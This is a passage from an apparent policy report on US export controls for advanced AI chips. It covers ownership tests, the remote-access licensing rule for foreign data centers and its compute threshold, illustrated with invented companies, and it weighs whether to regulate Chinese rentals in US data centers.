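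### Minority owners and companies that move

Suppose instead that two Chinese companies hold 30% and 25% of Kallang directly, and Singaporean investors hold the other 45%. No Chinese company has a majority, so Kallang probably has no parent in China and passes the headquarters test, unless a shareholder agreement lets one of the Chinese owners run it. The Affiliates Rule adds together the stakes of listed owners. If both Chinese companies are listed, their combined 55% is enough for the rule to cover Kallang, which then faces whichever owner's restrictions are stricter. If only the 30% owner is listed, the rule does not cover Kallang, though a seller would have to treat the stake as a red flag.

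If neither owner is listed, Kallang could be majority Chinese-owned and still avoid every test except location. Closing this gap would take a test that adds up the stakes of all owners from restricted regions, whether or not BIS has listed them. BIS has taken a small step in that direction by requiring due diligence under the remote access rule to cover any Chinese ownership or control of a data center's customers, but the license requirement still depends on headquarters.

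Relocation is harder to deal with. Suppose Kallang began as a startup in Hangzhou, and its founders created a new parent company in Singapore and moved there with the senior staff. No company in China owns any part of Kallang. The table shows the result of each test for the three versions of Kallang, leaving aside Singapore's own license requirement, which has applied since November 2026.

| Test | Shanghai company owns 60% of a 60% owner | Two Chinese companies own 30% and 25% | Startup moved from Hangzhou to Singapore |
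|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Headquarters | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered, if BIS accepts the move |
| Ownership (Affiliates Rule, suspended) | Covered if the Shanghai company is listed | Covered if both owners are listed | Covered only if listed companies own half |
| Name on the Entity List | Covered only if Kallang is listed | Covered only if Kallang is listed | Covered only if Kallang is listed |

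It is unclear whether BIS would accept the move if most of the engineers are still in Hangzhou. The founders' nationality doesn't decide the outcome under any of the four tests. BIS could put the company on the Entity List, but it would need specific facts about that company. The fact that the company was once Chinese is probably not enough.

Whether a rule should cover a Chinese company that has relocated to Singapore depends on what the government is worried about. Moving the staff and servers removes much of the worry that chips or trained models will end up in China, but it doesn't help much if the worry is that Beijing can pressure founders who have family and colleagues there. Treating relocated companies as Chinese forever would also give engineers who might leave China to get American chips one less reason to go. AI developers face a similar choice when a Singapore subsidiary asks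 to buy access to their models.

### How broad the test should be

The main argument for a broad test is that companies can create subsidiaries cheaply, while officials need months to list them. BIS gave this as a reason for the Affiliates Rule, complaining that it had to keep publishing rules to add affiliates of companies it had already listed. Kharon, which sells corporate ownership data, found that some Chinese companies, including the chip designer Shanghai Biren, responded to a listing by launching new subsidiaries that were not themselves restricted. It also identified a firm in the network around another listed company, Beijing E-Science, that was founded one week after the listing.

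Kharon profits from rules that make exporters check ownership, so it has an interest in such findings, though company registration dates leave little room for interpretation. The E-Science case supports a 50% test less than it first appears to. Kharon describes owners passing their shares to relatives or close associates while the companies kept the same addresses, and an ownership percentage won't reveal that. In such cases, BIS has to rely on its separate ban on dealing with anyone the seller has reason to know is a front for a listed company.

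In another of Kharon's cases, procurement records show that Haucore, a subsidiary of the server maker Inspur, was buying advanced components from Western companies and selling finished products to China's defense sector before BIS listed it. Kharon reports that in 2021 Haucore supplied a laser diode to an institute of the academy that BIS describes as responsible for research on China's nuclear weapons program. Although this was only one diode, the Entity List is meant to cut off institutes of this kind.

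Opponents of a broad test argue that sellers often can't find out who owns their customers. In its formal comment to BIS (USCBC 2025), the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business with China, said the Affiliates Rule led firms to pause or end many kinds of harmless trade, including in medical goods, because ownership records were incomplete or unobtainable. The council speaks for companies that lose sales, but BIS acknowledged much the same problem with privately held firms. BIS estimated that the rule would add 245 license applications a year, which at its standard 29.4 minutes each is about 120 hours of paperwork for the entire economy. The estimate leaves out the ownership searches and the sales that companies gave up.

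The rule would also harm some firms from friendly countries. Because the threshold is 50% rather than a majority, a joint venture owned equally by a German manufacturer and a listed Chinese company is restricted. BIS evidently expected this, since it issued a temporary license for joint ventures with American and allied partners, but the license was to last only 60 days.

A broad rule also risks retaliation. Squire Patton Boggs (2025), another law firm, describes the suspension as one side of an exchange between Trump and Xi Jinping. According to the White House fact sheet on the deal, China agreed to suspend the sweeping export controls on rare earths that it had announced on October 9, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. China had other grievances that autumn, so the timing doesn't prove that the rule provoked the controls. But China seems to have wanted the rule gone badly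 enough to make concessions, and a broad rule restricts less than a narrow one if Washington trades it away after six weeks.

A broader test also changes how companies try to get around it. One commentator quoted by Asia Times after the May 2026 guidance expected Chinese firms to use more intermediaries, buy cloud services that come with advanced chips, and form research partnerships in less regulated countries.

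The complaints about cost are much stronger for ordinary goods than for AI servers. Tracing the owners of a customer who wants a few laboratory instruments may cost more than the profit on the sale. AI servers are expensive and buyers usually want many of them, so a thorough ownership search adds little to the price. This favors applying a broad company test to a short list of products. The headquarters test does roughly this for advanced AI chips, except that it doesn't add up minority stakes.

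The business council proposed two ways to make the Affiliates Rule easier to comply with. BIS would publish an indicative list of affiliates, and a seller who had done commercially reasonable checks could rely on those checks for 365 days. The list would especially help small exporters who can't afford Kharon's services. A 365-day period may be fine for medical supplies, but it is too long for AI chips if a customer's owners can set up a new company within a week.

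## Licensing computing power rented from data centers abroad

For rented chips, BIS applies the headquarters test to a data center's customers as well as to its owner. For example, Dovre Cloud, an invented Norwegian company with a data center outside Oslo, has no foreign owners, so it can normally buy H100s without a license. Since November 19, 2026, however, its suppliers have needed a license if they know that Dovre will rent enough computing power to Chinese companies. The conditions are in section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS added through the remote access rule.

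The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license for advanced chips going to data centers "wherever located" that serve companies from arms-embargoed nations. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) incorrectly described the rule as restricting sales to data centers "in arms-embargoed nations". Advanced chips for data centers in China already required a license. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news item based on the research firm's work, describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export, which isn't quite right either. BIS requires a license for sending chips to a data center or changing their use once they are there. Neither happens when a US company buys chips and runs them in Texas, so rentals on US soil fall outside the rule.

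### What section 744.24 requires

Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a license if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to restricted companies. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule covers entries 3A090 and 4A090 and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. It also covers products that meet the same chip limits but that BIS classifies mainly for another feature, such as encryption.

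"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in the EAR, and the test applies at the time of the transaction. A distributor that makes honest checks and ships servers to Dovre in March doesn't break the rule if Dovre signs a large Chinese tenant in June. But BIS expects data centers, foreign chip plants and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. A distributor that never asked about tenants would have trouble claiming it didn't know about them.

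The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so Dovre can't avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will rent to a Chinese company. The rule also covers computing power "to or for" the company, and "for" seems to include cases where an operator runs a customer's jobs itself and hands over the results.

Section 744.24 applies its test to the data center rather than the individual chip. Under a literal reading, once restricted customers have more than 12,000,000 TPP at Dovre's site, Dovre's suppliers need a license for every additional advanced chip they send there, including chips meant for a Norwegian hospital. This gives operators a strong reason to put Chinese customers in a separate building.

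BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", so a separate building only helps if it isn't linked to the others. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites that pool their hardware, workloads and data so that they operate "as a unified whole", even if only a digital connection joins them. Two sites hundreds of kilometers apart could qualify if one system assigns jobs to both. An ordinary internet connection presumably isn't enough, because otherwise every data center in the world would count as linked.

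The rule also covers changes of use after export. If Dovre bought its chips for Norwegian customers and later rents them to Chinese ones, crossing the threshold counts as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, must get the license, even if they took no part in the original sale.

Section 744.24 has no *de minimis* allowance. Under the ordinary EAR rules, a foreign-made product usually falls outside US control if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. Under section 744.24, a covered US-origin chip stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made system, however small its share of the system's price. Small rentals still need no license, because they fall below the TPP threshold.

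BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because it says they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose main product abroad is a recommender. But an H100 used to rank videos can also train a language model, and the two kinds of software are growing more alike. In 2025 the Chinese video company Kuaishou described a recommender, OneRec, that generates suggestions much as a language model generates text.

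BIS promises case-by-case review of license applications to rent computing power. It treats renting more leniently than buying, since a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that wants to buy 1,000 H100s faces a presumption of denial. The difference is defensible because an operator can cut off a tenant who breaks the terms. BIS hasn't had time to build up a record of decisions, but its H200 policy suggests what it may ask for. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants under that policy must describe how the recipient screens its own customers to keep military and weapons users from getting remote access.

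Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS's procedures allow up to 90 days for an ordinary application, not counting time spent waiting for missing information. An operator could therefore miss the deadline even if it applied on the first day and answered every question. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect got a shorter grace period, until December 21, 2026. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, so companies have evidently not waited to see how BIS handles applications.

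### Whether the threshold adds up all restricted customers

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from Dovre. Each has about 4.7 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they have about 14.2 million.

BIS's wording supports both readings. BIS refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in a restricted region when describing the new license requirement, but to "companies" when describing changes in use and existing services, and in the summary at the top of the rule. Lawyers and reporters also paraphrase the rule differently. Morrison Foerster uses the plural, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* and EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) use the singular.

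The combined total is the better reading. BIS is defining a kind of data center, one that supplies "significant volumes of compute to companies" from restricted regions, and the natural way to measure that supply is to add up what all those companies receive. Lawyers also routinely read a singular noun in a regulation as including the plural, but it is harder to read "companies" as meaning each company separately. Under the combined reading, Dovre would need a license for its three customers.

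There is a decent policy argument for counting customers separately. If BIS is worried that one developer will get enough computing power to train a dangerous model, it has little reason to add together the computing power of three unrelated customers. But this is an argument for changing the rule. Until BIS confirms what the rule means, an operator that counts all restricted customers together will be safe under either reading.

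### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. They usually come in servers of eight, so a customer can rent 94 servers without a license but needs one to rent 95.

Newer chips reach it sooner. Nvidia's GB200 rack holds 72 Blackwell processors and has an advertised speed of 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity. The dense speed is half that, or 360 quadrillion for the rack and 5 quadrillion (5,000 trillion) per processor. Multiplying 5,000 by 8 bits gives each processor a TPP of 40,000.

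| Chip | TPP | Number that equals the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,830 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 |
| One processor in a GB200 rack | about 40,000 | 300 |

Four full GB200 racks contain 288 processors and stay just under the limit. (Nvidia's name "GB200" strictly refers to a module with two of these processors, so 300 processors make 150 modules.)

Dividing 12,000,000 by 8 bits shows what all this hardware can do, namely 1.5 million trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1.5 × 10^18. Real training jobs keep chips only partly busy. At 40% utilization:

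1.5 × 10^18 × 0.4 = 6 × 10^17 operations per second

Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to roughly 5 × 10^24 operations. Reaching 10^26, the point at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have started controlling a closed model's weights, would take a little over five years.

Forty percent of the 8-bit peak is a high estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Based on the model's size and the amount of training text, the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the chips averaged around 17% of their 8-bit peak. At that rate, 758 H100s would need nearly 13 years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could repeat the V3 run in about five months. The threshold therefore keeps a single site from supporting the largest training runs, but still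 allows it to train a model like V3, which impressed many people two years ago. Developers also need fewer operations every year for the same result, so a fixed TPP limit becomes less restrictive over time.

The limit is looser still for running models. DeepSeek disclosed that on one day in February 2025 its public service used about 1,800 H800s on average to serve V3 and its reasoning model R1. A customer just under the threshold could have handled about two-fifths of that traffic from one data center. BIS gives "training or running" advanced models as reasons for the rule, but the threshold still allows quite a lot of running. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to adapt by training at home and running their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

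A customer can also split its rentals among operators. Suppose a Chinese lab rents 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. No operator needs a license if it has no other restricted customers, but the lab has 7,500 chips, enough to reach 10^26 operations in a little over six months at 40% utilization. Training one model on all of them would be considerably slower than in a single data center, because the sites would have to exchange updates over much slower connections. It might also make the ten sites "linked data centers", but no operator would know about the other nine. Running models on separate sites loses hardly any speed, because each site can answer different users. Nor do the parts of modern training in which a model makes millions of attempts at problems and learns from the successes, since separate sites can generate the attempts.

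The threshold measures speed rather than total use. A customer that rents 7,580 H100s for nine days therefore needs a license, while one that rents 758 for 90 days does not, even though both get the same number of operations.

The rule still has force, because the known deals were far above its threshold. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway have a combined TPP of about 72 million, six times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 in Japan total about 540 million, or 45 times the threshold. To stay under the limit, Tencent would have to split its order across at least 46 data centers with no links among them and no other restricted customers. That is possible in theory but impractical for a cloud business, and few operators build sites that small for such customers.

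### How an operator would apply the rule

Say that Dovre has two Chinese-controlled customers. A Shanghai game studio rents 300 H100s. Kallang Compute, the Singapore cloud firm whose chain of majority owners ends in Shanghai, rents 400. Together they rent about 11.1 million TPP. A hospital group from Shenzhen then asks to rent 60 more chips to analyze scans, which would bring the total to 760 chips and just over 12 million TPP.

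Dovre must first identify its customers and check them for any ownership or control from restricted regions, although a customer counts toward the threshold only under the headquarters test. The outcome depends on Kallang's ownership. If Kallang really has two Chinese minority owners and no parent, it probably doesn't count, and Dovre's restricted total falls to 360 chips. Dovre will mostly rely on documents that Kallang supplies. Because Kallang is also a cloud company, Dovre needs to know who rents from it, but Kallang may refuse to give its customer list to a competitor.

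Dovre next has to calculate the amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold in terms of access, so Dovre should probably count the most each customer can use at one time under its contract, rather than the customer's average use. A contract that lets the game studio borrow idle chips at night could push Dovre over the limit without its sales staff noticing. Dovre also has to include any restricted customers at linked sites, and it can't count what its customers rent from other operators.

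The studio might then say that 100 of its chips recommend games in its online store. If Dovre can subtract those, the total drops to 660 and the hospital group can have its chips. It is unclear how the exemption works when a customer uses one site for several purposes, and Dovre can't normally see what programs its tenants run. It can ask for a signed statement. It can also watch power use, since a recommender that serves shoppers gets busier when they are awake. But the studio also has to train its recommender, and from outside that looks like any other training job.

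Without the subtraction, signing the hospital group is a change in use that requires a license. At Dovre, responsibility for the license is clear because one company owns both the building and the chips. Elsewhere, a property firm may own the building, an investment fund may own the servers, and a cloud company may hold the customer contracts. BIS puts the duty on whoever makes the transfer, so each of the three companies can conclude that the duty belongs to one of the others.

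Dovre can turn down the hospital group, move some customers to an unlinked building, or apply for a license. If it turns the group down, it loses the rent on 60 chips. If it applies, it must explain all its Chinese customers to a foreign government and wait for an answer with no presumption in its favor. Most operators in this position will turn the hospital group down. The rule in effect favors whichever customers signed first, which is perverse here because the hospital group is the smallest of the three customers and quite possibly the least worrying.

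If Dovre does apply, the application can fail because a customer won't disclose its owners or because Dovre's safeguards don't convince BIS. Even after getting a license, Dovre will need a way to find out if Kallang's owners sell their shares, which they can do a month later.

### The dispute over past rentals

The rule has intensified the dispute over whether rentals before November 2026 were legal. BIS generally has five years to bring a case, and the fines could be large. It can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, and the chips in one large data center can cost over a billion dollars.

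BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and describes the older requirement as covering chips "for" companies headquartered in restricted regions. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), summarizing the May 2026 guidance, describes the same requirement as covering exports "to" such companies. Much of the dispute depends on which word applies. Dovre's chips plainly went to Dovre, but if Dovre had bought them because one Chinese tenant had asked for that model in that quantity, BIS could argue that they were for the tenant.

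The companies can point to BIS's opinion letters of 2009 and 2014, which treated remote computing as outside the EAR, and to years in which BIS saw rentals grow without publicly objecting. In August 2026, when BIS staff were mapping these rentals, Stanciuc still described them as legal. In *AI*, a newsletter post on Nvidia's business in Malaysia, Parekh (2026) goes further, calling the arrangement "a system the US government chose, and for good reasons". Parekh is a commentator rather than an export lawyer, and official tolerance doesn't make a violation legal. But courts dislike penalties for conduct that an agency gave people reason to think was allowed, so the published letters help the companies a lot.

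The design of the rule helps them too. If renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies had already been illegal, BIS would hardly have needed a new license requirement, let alone a 90-day grace period. BIS also warns operators that miss the deadline of "future export restrictions", where one would expect it to call continued service a violation. The likely reason is that an operator that bought its chips years ago and keeps its old tenants isn't exporting or transferring anything. BIS can refuse it new chips but may struggle to fine it for using the old ones.

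BIS would probably lose a case about an ordinary cloud company with a mix of customers. Its chances are better if a data center has a single Chinese tenant, particularly if the tenant chose the chips, paid for them in advance and could buy the servers at the end of the lease. Congress could settle the question for future rentals by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House and which Nanos and colleagues list among pending bills. The act would let BIS regulate remote access even if no chip moves or changes its use, but it would not make past rentals illegal.

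### What BIS could change

BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, while the rule is in force. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power as key issues for companies to raise. BIS could fix several of the problems above with a sentence each. It could state whether all restricted customers count together, how to treat a site that is partly a recommender, and whether an operator with a pending application may keep serving its customers after February 17. That date is only 29 days after comments close, so operators can't count on answers before then. Commenters may also need to convince people outside BIS, because BIS announced the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

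The most obvious way to tighten the rule is to lower the threshold, which is already below what BIS once considered a small quantity. An exception in the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer outside the restricted group receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, equal to about 1,700 H100s. At 1,200,000 TPP, a tenth of the present threshold, the limit would be 75 H100s, and the Chinese lab with ten unconnected suppliers would need a hundred of them. Training one large model across that many suppliers would be nearly hopeless. The lower limit would do less to stop the lab from running models, and it would also cover many game studios and hospitals whose computing officials in Washington are not worried about.

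A limit per customer would fit the security concern better. BIS would add up everything that one corporate family rents from all operators, and stop adding unrelated customers together. Dovre could then accept the hospital group without a license, while the lab with 7,500 chips would be ten times over the limit. But no operator can see a customer's total, so operators would have to report their restricted customers to BIS, and BIS would have to warn operators when a customer was close to its limit. Some foreign operators would object to sharing this information, or would face local confidentiality laws that forbid it.

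A complete ban on renting to restricted companies would remove the need to count chips. It would appeal to anyone who thinks running advanced models for Chinese companies is as dangerous as helping to train them, a defensible view now that so much depends on how many copies of a model a company can run. BIS could achieve most of the same effect under the present rule by refusing every application. But a ban would still depend on knowing who the customer is, so it wouldn't stop restricted companies from renting through shell companies or hidden resellers. It would also make smuggled chips, which BIS can't cut off, more valuable.

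BIS could instead require operators only to report which restricted companies rent from them, how many chips each company uses and who ultimately owns it. The H200 policy already requires something similar for remote users of licensed chips. Reporting would not have stopped Tencent's deal in Japan or ByteDance's in Norway, but BIS would have learned of both when they were signed, and officials could have based a threshold on real contracts instead of rough estimates. A reporting requirement that started at, say, 75 H100s would also give BIS most of the information it needs to enforce a limit per customer. The main weakness, which the ownership rules share, is that a lab determined to hide could have ten new companies sign one contract each.

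## Data centers inside the United States

The remote access rule does not limit rentals of chips in US data centers, because a chip that stays in the United States is never exported, reexported or transferred. The Shenzhen hospital group that Dovre turned away in Norway could therefore rent 60 H100s in Texas instead, and a Chinese AI lab could rent 60,000 there.

Shipping a chip from a plant in Taiwan to Texas isn't a reexport, since that term covers only shipments between two foreign countries. If the Texas operator later reassigns some chips from an American bank to a Chinese customer, that isn't an in-country transfer, because the term applies only within a foreign country. The same change in Malaysia would be an in-country transfer and could require a license. The deemed export rule doesn't cover the Texas case either, since a customer who rents chips normally receives no technology or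 source code.

A Chinese company can even buy chips for use in the United States through a subsidiary there. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Tan (2026) points out that sales to companies operating in the United States aren't exports, even when the buyer has a foreign parent. The headquarters test doesn't change this, because it only determines which exports and transfers need a license. The subsidiary would need a license to ship its servers to Shanghai, but not to run them in Virginia.

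BIS warned in May 2025 that an American cloud company may need a license, wherever the chips are, if it knows that a Chinese customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few customers will disclose such a purpose, and cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run.

### How much Chinese companies rent in the United States

The Center for Technology and Statecraft attributes 13% of China's remote access to American data centers, and ByteDance accounts for most of that share. According to Rogelberg, the Center expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from US cloud companies by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

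The table shows what the range means if each chip is a B200. The last column assumes that rentals in other countries supply about 960,000 H100-equivalents, as the Center's central figures imply, and excludes other Chinese customers in the United States.

| ByteDance's chips in the US | Multiple of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold | Days to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilization | Share of China's remote access |
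|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 64 | about 2% |
| 60,000 | 180 | 11 | about 13% |
| 200,000 | 600 | 3 | about a third |

Even the low estimate is far above what an operator in Norway could supply without a license. The training times are optimistic because ByteDance would have to link all the chips and use them for nothing else, and it probably rents them from several companies at several sites. But the table shows that this route is small only if the central estimate is roughly right.

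The Center's estimate of ByteDance's chips may be low. Rogelberg also reports a projection, apparently from SemiAnalysis, that Chinese spending on computing power in US data centers will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At $400,000 for a server of eight, 60,000 chips cost about $3 billion, and even 200,000 cost only about $10 billion. The projection may include buildings, electricity and several years of rent, which would account for much of the difference. If it doesn't, either ByteDance has more chips than the Center estimates or other Chinese companies also rent substantial computing power.

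Some of the chips may serve TikTok's many American users rather than Chinese AI labs. ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business, which needs a lot of computing power near those users to rank and recommend videos. Abroad, BIS exempts this kind of work from the remote access rule. If TikTok's US business rents the chips itself, they would probably pass the headquarters test, because a 19.9% stake doesn't make ByteDance its parent. Chips that ByteDance rents on the business's behalf would not pass.

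Tan thinks Chinese companies most likely preferred data centers in other countries because Washington has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence inside US borders. But Tan was writing in May 2026, when a company could rent computing power in Malaysia or Japan without a license. Tan predicted that restricting only foreign rentals would push Chinese companies toward American data centers, and in November BIS restricted only foreign rentals.

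### Whether BIS already has the authority

BIS could regulate rentals abroad without a new law because it could attach its requirement to chip exports. Whether it could do something similar for data centers inside the United States depends on the Export Control Reform Act, which gives the executive branch power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and over certain activities of US persons.

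The statute's wording favors the view that BIS needs a new law. An H100 in Texas is an item, but it doesn't leave the country. BIS's opinion letters of 2009 and 2014 also make it awkward for BIS to argue that the computing power is itself an export. BIS could change its position, but since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

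The act lets BIS control what US persons do in connection with foreign military, security or intelligence services, and American cloud companies are US persons. BIS could therefore stop them from renting chips to a Chinese military laboratory, and perhaps to a company that builds surveillance systems for the police. It would be hard to justify using the same power to block rentals for ByteDance's ordinary business.

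BIS could also try to control exports of the finished model's weights, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done. This would cover some training on US soil, but it would not stop a foreign company from running its model in Texas and sending only the outputs home. It would also not cover weights that developers publish, as many Chinese labs do, because published material generally falls outside the EAR.

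Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared an emergency can also block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. ByteDance successfully challenged the first Trump administration's use of the act to ban TikTok in 2020, when federal judges blocked the ban partly because the act exempts informational materials such as films and publications. A contract for chips looks much less like a publication than TikTok does, so the government would have a better case this time, though ByteDance would certainly sue.

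A company would find it harder to sue over a BIS rule, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from most court review of agency decisions. It could still argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the statute, for instance when defending itself against a fine. BIS probably has the authority to stop rentals for military use, but probably not ordinary commercial rentals. The November rule is consistent with that reading, although BIS may also have left out American data centers because the administration wanted them to keep the business.

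### The Remote Access Security Act and the defense bill

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of this doubt by adding remote access to the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so that BIS could require a license for it. The bill defines remote access, roughly, as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection from somewhere other than the item's location. The item can be anywhere, so the definition covers remote use of a chip in Texas.

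The House passed a first version by voice vote in September 2024, but it did not advance in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler's revised bill passed the House on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had not passed it by early December.

BIS would have to write a rule before the act could stop anyone from renting a chip, and that rule would have to address American subsidiaries. Export law generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as a US person, so ByteDance could have a Delaware subsidiary sign the contract and American employees start the training jobs. BIS would want to treat that as access by ByteDance, but ByteDance's lawyers would argue that the subsidiary is not a "foreign person".

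Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) says that three unnamed sources told Reuters in November that some Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips overseas. The sources said the companies were doing this because they feared a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would speed up the bill. A week later, the remote access rule took effect and made those overseas contracts the risky ones.

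Congress then took a different route, through the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, was the last lawmaker whose approval negotiators needed to add three export control bills. The defense bill's text came out on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the three, and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them.

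The defense bill, however, would make the Commerce Department issue a license requirement for remote access, Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. It would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It is unclear from McGuire's description whether the license requirement would apply to data centers in the United States. The provision could cover data centers in Texas if it makes remote access a controlled act of its own, but it would mostly repeat the November rule if it uses the existing terms of export law.

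Even a provision limited to foreign data centers would prevent BIS from dropping the requirement on its own. The administration suspended the Affiliates Rule to get a trade deal with China, and it would have a much harder time trading away a requirement that Congress had written into law. As of December 9, the House had not voted but could do so within days.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

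On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a less drastic rule, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Companies would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, source of payment and IP addresses, and identified its beneficial owners. They would also have had to require the same checks of their foreign resellers and certify to the department each year that their verification programs were working.

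The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report to the department, generally within 15 days, when a foreign customer's transaction could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. Biden's executive order on AI, which called for these reports, set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. The department could also have barred or restricted accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in particular countries. It based the proposal on emergency powers, so it didn't need to classify rentals as exports.

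The department took comments until April 29, 2024, but had issued no final rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the AI reports. The identity checks were based on a different order, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term and did not revoke. His administration could therefore have finished that part of the rule without adopting a Biden policy, but it appears not to have done so.

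The proposal would have worked quite well in the ByteDance case. ByteDance isn't hiding its identity, so the identity checks would have worked, and the department would have learned of any large enough model it trained. A smaller customer using a shell company would have been harder to catch. The 10^26 threshold also would not have covered a company that only ran models, however many chips it rented.

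### Supervising the route or closing it

American officials have powers over a data center in Virginia that they lack over one in Malaysia. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners outside the country. Tan argues that renting computing power to Chinese AI developers might therefore let those agencies see what the developers can do, since the cloud companies are technically able to monitor workloads, though they say they don't.

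It is hard to know how useful this surveillance would be. If Chinese companies avoid American data centers because they expect to be watched, the jobs they still run there are the ones they don't mind the US government seeing. An analyst might learn a lot about TikTok's recommender and very little about ByteDance's next frontier model. The surveillance act's main program for targeting foreigners also bars the government from targeting US persons, which generally include companies incorporated in the United States. The government can target an engineer who logs in from Beijing, but not an American employee of a Delaware subsidiary.

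Supporters of leaving the route open also say that Washington can cut it off if Chinese AI becomes more threatening. As Tan describes the argument, the administration can do this only once, so acting early wastes future leverage. That makes more sense for a total ban than for licensing, which BIS can tighten and loosen, as it has with the H200. In any case, Washington has little leverage at present, because BIS probably can't stop an ordinary commercial rental and using the emergency powers would invite a lawsuit. Anyone who wants to keep the route open but be able to close it quickly therefore has good reason to support the Remote Access Security Act.

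American companies also earn money from these rentals. Tencent's deal in Japan works out at $80,000 per chip over the life of the contract. At that price, ByteDance's 60,000 chips would bring in $4.8 billion. A ban would cost the cloud companies less than that, because they could rent the chips to someone else, probably quickly while Blackwells are scarce. It would cost them more if supply caught up with demand.

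Supporters of closing the route argue that a model trained in Texas is just as capable as one trained in Shenzhen. Tan calls it logically inconsistent to restrict chip sales while letting the same buyers use the chips remotely. Lawler has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. Supporters also worry that cheap access to American chips helps Chinese companies catch up with their American competitors.

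One counterargument Tan reports is that individual renters are fairly small. For example, INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, enough to adapt a frontier model but, in Tan's view, far too few to train a new one. This argument doesn't apply to ByteDance, which the Center estimates has about 26 times as many chips in the United States.

The November rule has made the inconsistency worse. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway now need a license if the operator wants to keep buying American chips, while 30 times as many in the United States need none. This difference is easy to defend if American supervision is much better than Norwegian supervision, but Washington has so far required very little supervision. The rule also shifts business from allied cloud companies to American ones, which makes it harder to present as a security measure.

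If BIS gets the authority, it could apply the foreign threshold domestically, with the same exemption for recommender systems. Tan suggests starting with strict identity checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, auditing customers who pass a certain amount of computing power, and reviewing licenses only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. A limit on each customer's total computing power would be easier to enforce in the United States than abroad, because a handful of American companies own most of the large clusters. The US government can order them to report their Chinese customers without asking another government.

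Reporting should come before any license requirement. The high estimate of ByteDance's chip count is 20 times the low one, and a license requirement based on either could turn out to be pointless or very expensive. The cloud companies know how many chips they rent to ByteDance and could probably tell the Commerce Department within a week. Finding out whether the chips serve TikTok or train a rival to American models would take longer, because ByteDance would have to explain its workloads and someone would have to check the explanation.

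## Chips diverted through third countries or made abroad for Chinese designers

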